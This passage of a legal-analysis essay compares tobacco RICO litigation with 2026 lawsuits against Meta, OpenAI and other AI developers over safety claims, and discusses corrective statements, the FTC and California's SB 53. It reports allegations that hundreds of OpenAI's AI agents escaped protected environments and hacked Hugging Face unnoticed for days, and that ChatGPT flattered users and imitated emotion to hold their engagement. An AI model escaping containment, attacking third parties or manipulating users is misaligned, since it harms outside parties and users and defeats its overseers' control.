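The states have had more success against Meta using consumer-protection law, which usually requires less proof than RICO. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found the company liable and ordered it to pay up to $375 million, TheWrap reported. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, accused Meta of putting profits before children's safety and misleading the public about risks it knew of. He said the state would seek further penalties and court-ordered changes to protect children. Any order about what Meta must tell the public would have to come from a judge rather than the jury.

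A much larger case, the closest completed parallel to the tobacco litigation, ended five months later. Forty-seven states, the District of Columbia and three territories had alleged that Meta designed Facebook and Instagram to addict young people and misrepresented the risks, according to Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026). Meta settled in the second week of a trial on claims by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. On August 26, 2026, a federal judge in Oakland approved the settlement as a consent judgment, which means the court entered it as its own order.

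Meta agreed to pay about $12.7 billion over ten years, Scientific American reported. It will pay another $5.3 billion if YouTube and TikTok accept similar limits on teenagers' use and match that sum. The DC Attorney General put the maximum total slightly lower, at $17.1 billion. The basic payment is about $1.3 billion a year. The California group estimates that the 1998 settlement cost the cigarette makers between $8 billion and $9.6 billion a year over its first 25 years, not adjusted for inflation. Meta's settlement is considerably smaller, though the gap is narrower per company because several cigarette makers shared the tobacco payments.

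The judgment's restriction on Meta's public statements resembles part of Kessler's injunction. The California Attorney General said that Meta may make no further false, misleading or deceptive statements about its safety features. This ban protects future users but does not by itself correct what earlier users and their parents believed. In the government's view, the corrective statements in the tobacco case were meant to make that kind of correction.

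The states did get an independent auditor, who will have wide access to Meta's information, report regularly and be free to take concerns to the attorneys general. The government failed to get similar oversight of the cigarette makers because Kessler and the D.C. Circuit both refused a monitor. A considerable advantage of settling is that a defendant can agree to payments and oversight that a judge could not impose under RICO.

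The drawback of the consent judgment is that no court ruled on the facts. Consent judgments usually contain no admission of wrongdoing, and Meta (2026) presented this one as building on its "longstanding efforts to empower parents and support teens". It described the time limits, night-time blocks and muting of notifications during school hours as a new industry standard, and called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt them. The announcement gives little indication that almost every state had accused the company of deception, whereas the cigarette makers' 2017 notices had to mention a federal court.

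Some critics thought the Meta settlement did not address the main problem. In the Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026), deputy director Katharina Kopp argued that Meta earns nearly all its money by selling young people's attention to advertisers, so designs that hold their attention are the business itself. A similar complaint could be made about Kessler's order, which let the companies keep selling cigarettes. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, was less troubled by such objections, pointing out that settlements are compromises and rarely satisfy advocacy groups with a mission.

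### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and on public nuisance, a claim that a defendant's conduct endangers the community. The complaint expressly disclaims any federal claim, so it does not use the federal racketeering statute.

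The state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe, trustworthy and reliable when it was none of these. It cites posts assuring parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, posts promoting it for managing one's health, and Altman's description of a later model as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The state says the advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong or invent information. The alleged consequences include ChatGPT helping mass shooters, encouraging suicide and causing addiction among minors.

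Kessler relied mostly on internal company documents, while Florida's case on reliability relies on outside evidence, such as an international study in which about 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news misrepresented it. That study tested how well several companies' chatbots work, so it doesn't show what OpenAI knew when it advertised.

The complaint does come close to the tobacco pattern at one point, where it contrasts OpenAI's private and public words. In 2015, OpenAI promised to work for humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2017, according to the state, its executives were privately discussing a switch to a for-profit company, and one passage reads "Making the money for us sounds great and all." However, this contrast concerns OpenAI's motives rather than the safety of ChatGPT, and a note from 2017 cannot show that the 2015 promise was false when OpenAI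 made it.

Florida wants the court to stop the practices, abate the alleged nuisance and hold Altman personally liable. Its formal request for relief asks the court to end the misrepresentation and failure to warn, but does not mention corrective statements. An order to warn could give users new information without requiring OpenAI to tell them that its earlier claims were misleading.

### Eight more states

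On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the attorneys general coordinated the suits and share the same lawyers, and that long passages are identical. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026) reported that the states want strong safeguards, particularly for young users.

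The main allegation is again that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. The states say it kept up a façade through its largely abandoned non-profit status, the minimum ages it stated for its app, and an allegedly unfulfilled pledge to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research. The pledge may help the states most, since a court could compare it directly with the company's records.

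They also allege that OpenAI knew of dangers because whistleblowers and other insiders had pointed them out, yet rushed out releases without enough testing. This allegation is the most similar to the tobacco findings. Other claims are closer to the states' case against Meta. The chatbot allegedly flatters users and imitates emotion to keep them engaged, and the company allegedly collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa has added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

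In mid-October, Bernard and Hendrix expected Florida's suit and the eight new ones to proceed in parallel in nine state courts. That week, the group Tech Justice Law also filed four suits for people allegedly harmed by OpenAI's products, having already filed a dozen with other lawyers. These private suits are the nearest equivalent to the smokers' injury suits.

### A suit built on the companies' own warnings

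Four non-profit groups, including the consumer advocates Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco on November 12, 2026, under California's unfair-competition law. Their suit starts from statements acknowledging danger, whereas the cigarette makers denied it for decades. The groups want an injunction but no damages. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) describes the aim as stopping the development of advanced AI systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks.

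The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs quote the companies at length in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*. Altman said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. A Google DeepMind paper discussed harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The plaintiffs accept all this as true and object that the companies are building the technology anyway, with no realistic plan for controlling it. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* also described the central allegation as knowingly creating catastrophic risk.

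The groups also allege that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped from protected environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. This allegation matters to their case because some of the quotations are more than a decade old, and a warning about future machines is weak evidence that today's machines are unlawful.

Used in this way, the warnings are evidence that the companies knew of the risks, but poor evidence that they deceived anyone, since they made many of the warnings in public. A cigarette maker that had spoken so frankly in 1954 could not have run the fraud that Kessler found. Yet frankness about one risk does not excuse a misleading claim about another. OpenAI now faces both accusations, and they are compatible because a company can warn policymakers that future AI may be catastrophic while giving parents an overly favorable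 account of the chatbot their children already use.

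## Would the same law and the same remedy fit AI companies' claims about safety?

Two statements by OpenAI make good test cases. One is a LinkedIn post saying that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", which Florida cites as an assurance to parents. The other is a pledge to give 20% of the company's computing power to a "superalignment" team, set up to stop very capable AI from turning against people. According to the Florida Attorney General, the team received only 1% to 2%, and one of its researchers said most of that was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. OpenAI later dissolved the team. Fraud law treats the post, which describes a current product, differently from the pledge, which concerns future conduct.

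### Facts, promises, opinions and forecasts

A statement of present fact is false if it did not match the facts when the company made it. A broken promise is fraud only if the company did not intend to keep it when making it, and the government must prove that. An opinion or forecast can be fraudulent if the company does not believe it, or if it is misleading because the company left out facts it knew, but an honest forecast that turns out wrong is not fraud.

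Courts also disregard puffery, which is vague praise that no reasonable buyer would rely on. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes how a federal judge in Michigan applied this rule in a shareholder suit against General Motors and its self-driving subsidiary, Cruise. The judge held that investors could not sue over the phrase "fully driverless", which they would have taken to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car, but could sue over "Level 4 autonomy", because an engineering standard defines that term.

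Under that approach, the word "safe" alone is probably puffery, and "helps" weakens the claim further. "By default" is more specific, since a parent could reasonably take it to mean that protections apply without anyone turning them on. The 20% figure is even more precise, but a court would need the exact terms of the pledge, including which computing power it covered and over what period.

### The teen-safety claim

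Florida alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has no age check and that the paid version asks for an age without verifying it. OpenAI's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, work only if a family links its accounts, and even then parents get alerts only in "limited situations". If this is right, much of the protection is not on by default. OpenAI could answer that it automatically applies other safeguards to accounts it believes belong to teenagers, and the dispute would then be about how well those work.

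The evidence would have to match the version of the product in use when OpenAI made the claim. Florida cites a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, whose researchers posed as teenagers and obtained detailed plans for drug use and extreme dieting. News of the study appeared in August 2025, before OpenAI introduced parental controls, so it is weak evidence about anything OpenAI said later. The tobacco lawyers rarely had this problem because cigarettes changed slowly, whereas OpenAI released new models in both March and April 2026.

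Specific intent would depend on what the people who approved the claim knew. Florida points to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which acknowledged that the model might give advice on committing crimes. It also alleges that OpenAI rushed a later model, GPT-4o, through one week of safety evaluation to launch before a Google release, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. The report shows that OpenAI knew of a risk, but OpenAI disclosed that risk by publishing it. The GPT-4o allegations suggest recklessness about one model in 2024, but they do not show an intention to mislead parents about the safeguards in a later one.

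### The computing pledge

The gap between 20% and 2% is large enough to suggest that nobody planned to meet the target. The best evidence would be the company's computing budget from the time of the announcement. If the budget set aside 20% and managers later diverted the machines to products, OpenAI broke a promise. If the budget never set aside close to 20%, the promise was probably false from the start. Prosecutors would have an easier case if OpenAI had later said that the team was already receiving its share, because that would be a statement of present fact that they could check against usage logs.

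Another weakness of the superalignment pledge as a basis for a RICO case is that mail and wire fraud require a scheme to obtain money or property. The teen-safety claim could qualify, at least where parents pay for a subscription. It is less clear who paid OpenAI because of the pledge. Investors might have, but the government would have to prove that the pledge was part of a plan to get their money.

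### Pattern, enterprise and repetition

Two predicate acts would be easy to find among OpenAI's posts and emails, but RICO also requires that the acts be related and that they continue or threaten to continue. A slogan for parents and a research pledge had different audiences and purposes, so a court might not see them as parts of one scheme.

An enterprise covering the whole AI industry looks implausible without something like the cigarette makers' 1953 meeting. The government could instead treat OpenAI alone as the enterprise, but it would then have to name executives or other companies as defendants, because a defendant must be distinct from the enterprise it is accused of running.

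The teen-safety claim is the stronger of the two on repetition, because OpenAI still markets ChatGPT to families and often releases new models, which gives it many chances to make similar claims. Better safeguards and more candid advertising would count in OpenAI's favour, as Liggett's disclosures did for Liggett. The superalignment team no longer exists, so to show repetition there, the government would need evidence of other pledges that OpenAI made with no intention of keeping them.

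| Element | Records needed for the teen-safety claim | Records needed for the computing pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Falsity | Test results for teenage accounts, by model version; error rates of any age checks | Computing budgets and usage logs |
| Specific intent | Drafts and approvals of the post; safety reports its approvers had read | Plans and messages from the time of the announcement |
| Pattern | Similar claims in advertisements and app stores | Later statements repeating the pledge, and who received them |
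| Enterprise | Records of who directed the marketing | Records of who made and controlled the pledge |
| Likely repetition | Current marketing plans and user complaints | Current safety pledges and internal checks on them |

Investigators may get such records sooner than the tobacco lawyers did. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in late September 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He was investigating the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

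New laws also create records. Pao and colleagues note that Connecticut now requires large developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of employees' internal reports of catastrophic risk. Such a summary would be direct evidence of what executives knew, which Kessler often had to infer. In the Cruise case, the company had suggested publicly that its car stopped on hitting a pedestrian, when the car had dragged her about 20 feet. The judge compared those statements with what Cruise had to report to regulators, and found the difference was enough to let the claims of falsity and intent go forward.

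### Elon Musk's racketeering claims

Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, included RICO claims in his suit over its move towards profit. He and his AI company, xAI, alleged that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Microsoft and OpenAI's for-profit arms had run OpenAI as a racketeering enterprise that exploited his donations.

In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers (2025) dismissed these claims on May 1, 2025. Musk had repeated the words of the statute without showing how the defendants ran OpenAI through a pattern of racketeering. She wrote that developing technology and creating subsidiaries "are not predicate acts". Two further RICO theories, about investing racketeering income and gaining control of an enterprise, required an injury separate from the fraud. The plaintiffs tried to combine Musk's lost donations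 with competitive harm to xAI, but had not pleaded that he and xAI were legally the same.

The judge let the plaintiffs revise their claims, but dismissed the new version that August. MLex's *Microsoft, OpenAI win dismissal of claims in Musk's US case* (2025) quotes her finding that the 2015 and 2017 communications with Musk did not show "the operation of OpenAI as a fraudulent enterprise". She also found that the additional misrepresentations he alleged lacked the necessary detail. The Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025) reports that the dismissal was with prejudice, so Musk could not file the claims again.

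This ruling does not protect AI companies from RICO in general. In May 2025 the same judge allowed Musk's ordinary fraud claim to proceed because OpenAI's alleged promises to remain a non-profit were specific enough not to be puffery. In her view, the same promises could therefore support a fraud claim without amounting to racketeering. No court decided whether they were fraudulent. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial. The judge dismissed the remaining claims after an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

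Unlike Musk and other private plaintiffs, the Justice Department would not have to prove an injury to its own business or property. It could also rely on statements to millions of customers instead of correspondence with one donor. But it would still have to connect particular false statements to the way the defendants ran OpenAI, which Musk failed to do.

### Do public warnings defeat the comparison?

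The cigarette makers jointly denied harms they knew about, whereas AI executives compete with one another and often publicise the dangers of their technology. Florida's complaint quotes Altman's warnings about AI that could design pathogens or hack computer systems. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI wanted the state to toughen a safety law the company had once opposed. Such public statements make it hard to accuse these companies of a joint campaign to hide the risks of AI.

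Fraud law applies to particular statements, so a general warning does not excuse a false assurance about one product. For example, a car maker's truthful warning that driving kills people would not excuse a lie about a brake test.

The objection is a good answer to a RICO case against the whole industry, because rivals that publish warnings are unlikely to be conspiring, but it is a poor answer to a case over one company's claims about one product.

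### Could a court order corrective statements?

The D.C. Circuit allowed the tobacco statements under the lenient *Zauderer* test, which covers factual and uncontroversial disclosures. Courts have since made the "uncontroversial" requirement harder to satisfy. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, trace the change to *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Supreme Court struck down disclosures that California required of crisis pregnancy centres. The Court held that abortion was anything but an uncontroversial topic.

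In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld a required notice about radiation from mobile phones. But courts have struck down cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical found in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk. The Ninth Circuit also blocked two California laws under strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law to pass. One required social media companies to report how they handled topics such as hate speech and misinformation, and the other required online businesses to give their views on the risk of harm to children.

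xAI is now testing how these rules apply to AI. It sued over AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. In the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he treats the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare models. He was inclined to see them as factual and uncontroversial, but chose the stricter *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court has made little use of *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He found "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win in the end.

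xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* Legal experts quoted or described in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* fear that a broad ruling could undo similar laws elsewhere.

Bernal's reasoning threatens corrective statements less than transparency laws. The Supreme Court designed the *Zauderer* test for cases where a company has misled its customers, so even judges who read the test narrowly should be willing to apply it once a court has found that a company did so. Some risk remains because, as Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest, judges are more cautious about disclosures that make a product look harmful or undercut the company's own message, and a corrective statement usually does both.

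### An illustrative statement

Suppose a court had found Florida's allegations about age checks and parental controls to be true, and had reviewed new tests of the current product. A statement modelled on the final tobacco text might read:

> A Federal Court has ordered OpenAI to make this statement about teenagers' use of ChatGPT.
>
> - The free version of ChatGPT does not verify users' ages.
> - Parents receive alerts only if they link their account to their child's, and then only in limited situations.
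> - Parents cannot get a record of what their child has told ChatGPT.
> - In [month and year], ChatGPT gave detailed plans for drug use in [number] of [number] tests by researchers posing as 13-year-olds.

Every line of the corrective statement gives a fact about the present product or a completed test. To comply with the D.C. Circuit's rulings on wording, the statement omits both "Here is the truth" and any mention that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe. It would still make that claim awkward for OpenAI to repeat. The court would have to let OpenAI revise the statement whenever the product changed, or the correction could become false. If publication were delayed as long as it was in the tobacco case, the product described would be gone long before the statement appeared.

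A statement such as "Advanced AI has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe" would be much harder to defend. Experts disagree widely about this forecast, and no test can confirm the number. If scientific disagreement made the glyphosate warning controversial, this statement would fail more clearly. The company would also have to endorse an opinion, and customers would learn little about the product they are buying. The statement would be hard to justify under RICO as well, because it would not obviously prevent any particular lie. A court could more safely require a company to publish the result of its own risk assessment for a named model, because the existence and result of that assessment are facts.

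### Corrective advertising by the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertising without proving intent, an enterprise or a pattern. Its power to order corrections comes from *Warner-Lambert v. FTC* (1977), a case about the mouthwash Listerine. Warner-Lambert had falsely advertised Listerine for decades as protection against colds and sore throats, and the commission ordered it to include a correction in its next $10 million of advertising.

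The D.C. Circuit upheld most of the order. It accepted that a correction is proper when advertising has helped create a false belief that matters to buyers and will outlast the advertisements. RICO excludes this reasoning because the reasoning relies on the lingering effects of old claims. But the judges removed the correction's opening words, "Contrary to prior advertising", which they thought unnecessary where the company had not set out to deceive. They left open whether such an admission might suit a case of deliberate deception.

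For the teen-safety claim, the commission would need evidence, probably from surveys, that parents had come to believe the claim and would go on believing it. It has already asked companies some relevant questions. In September 2025, according to Pao and colleagues, it ordered those offering companion chatbots to explain what they had told users and parents about features, intended audiences and negative effects.

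### State law and California's SB 53

State consumer-protection law is broader in one respect. Florida's statute bans unfair practices as well as deceptive ones, so the state can sue over a failure to verify ages or warn users even if no advertisement was false. California took a similar route in November 2026. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a suit alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that the accusations include deceptive safety claims.

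California also has a rule written for AI. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most capable models. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, they may not make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not misstate their compliance with their own published safety frameworks. The ban exempts only statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement can break the law, whereas fraud requires intent or recklessness.

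The penalties are small. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps them at $1 million per violation, applies them only to large developers and lets only the attorney general sue. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Employees may supply some of the evidence, because the law protects those who report false statements about a company's framework, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains.

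SB 53 would not cover the claim about teenagers, because it defines catastrophic risk as the risk of mass casualties or enormous damage from a single incident. OpenAI's pledge of computing power to prevent AI from disempowering humanity is much closer to the law's subject, but it predates the law.

The law's first year has exposed other gaps. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI might have broken it by releasing new models without risk assessments it had committed to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). That same month, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the statute did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. Bonta's suit over OpenAI's conduct can draw on claims of deception and public nuisance, which do not depend on SB 53. The ban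 may also lead companies to say less about catastrophic risk to avoid liability, though large developers cannot stay silent altogether, because the same law makes them publish summaries of their risk assessments.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has a similar rule. Developers must send the state confidential summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Pao and colleagues write that the act explicitly forbids materially false or misleading statements in these submissions. Such a rule protects regulators first, and the public benefits only if regulators act on what they learn.
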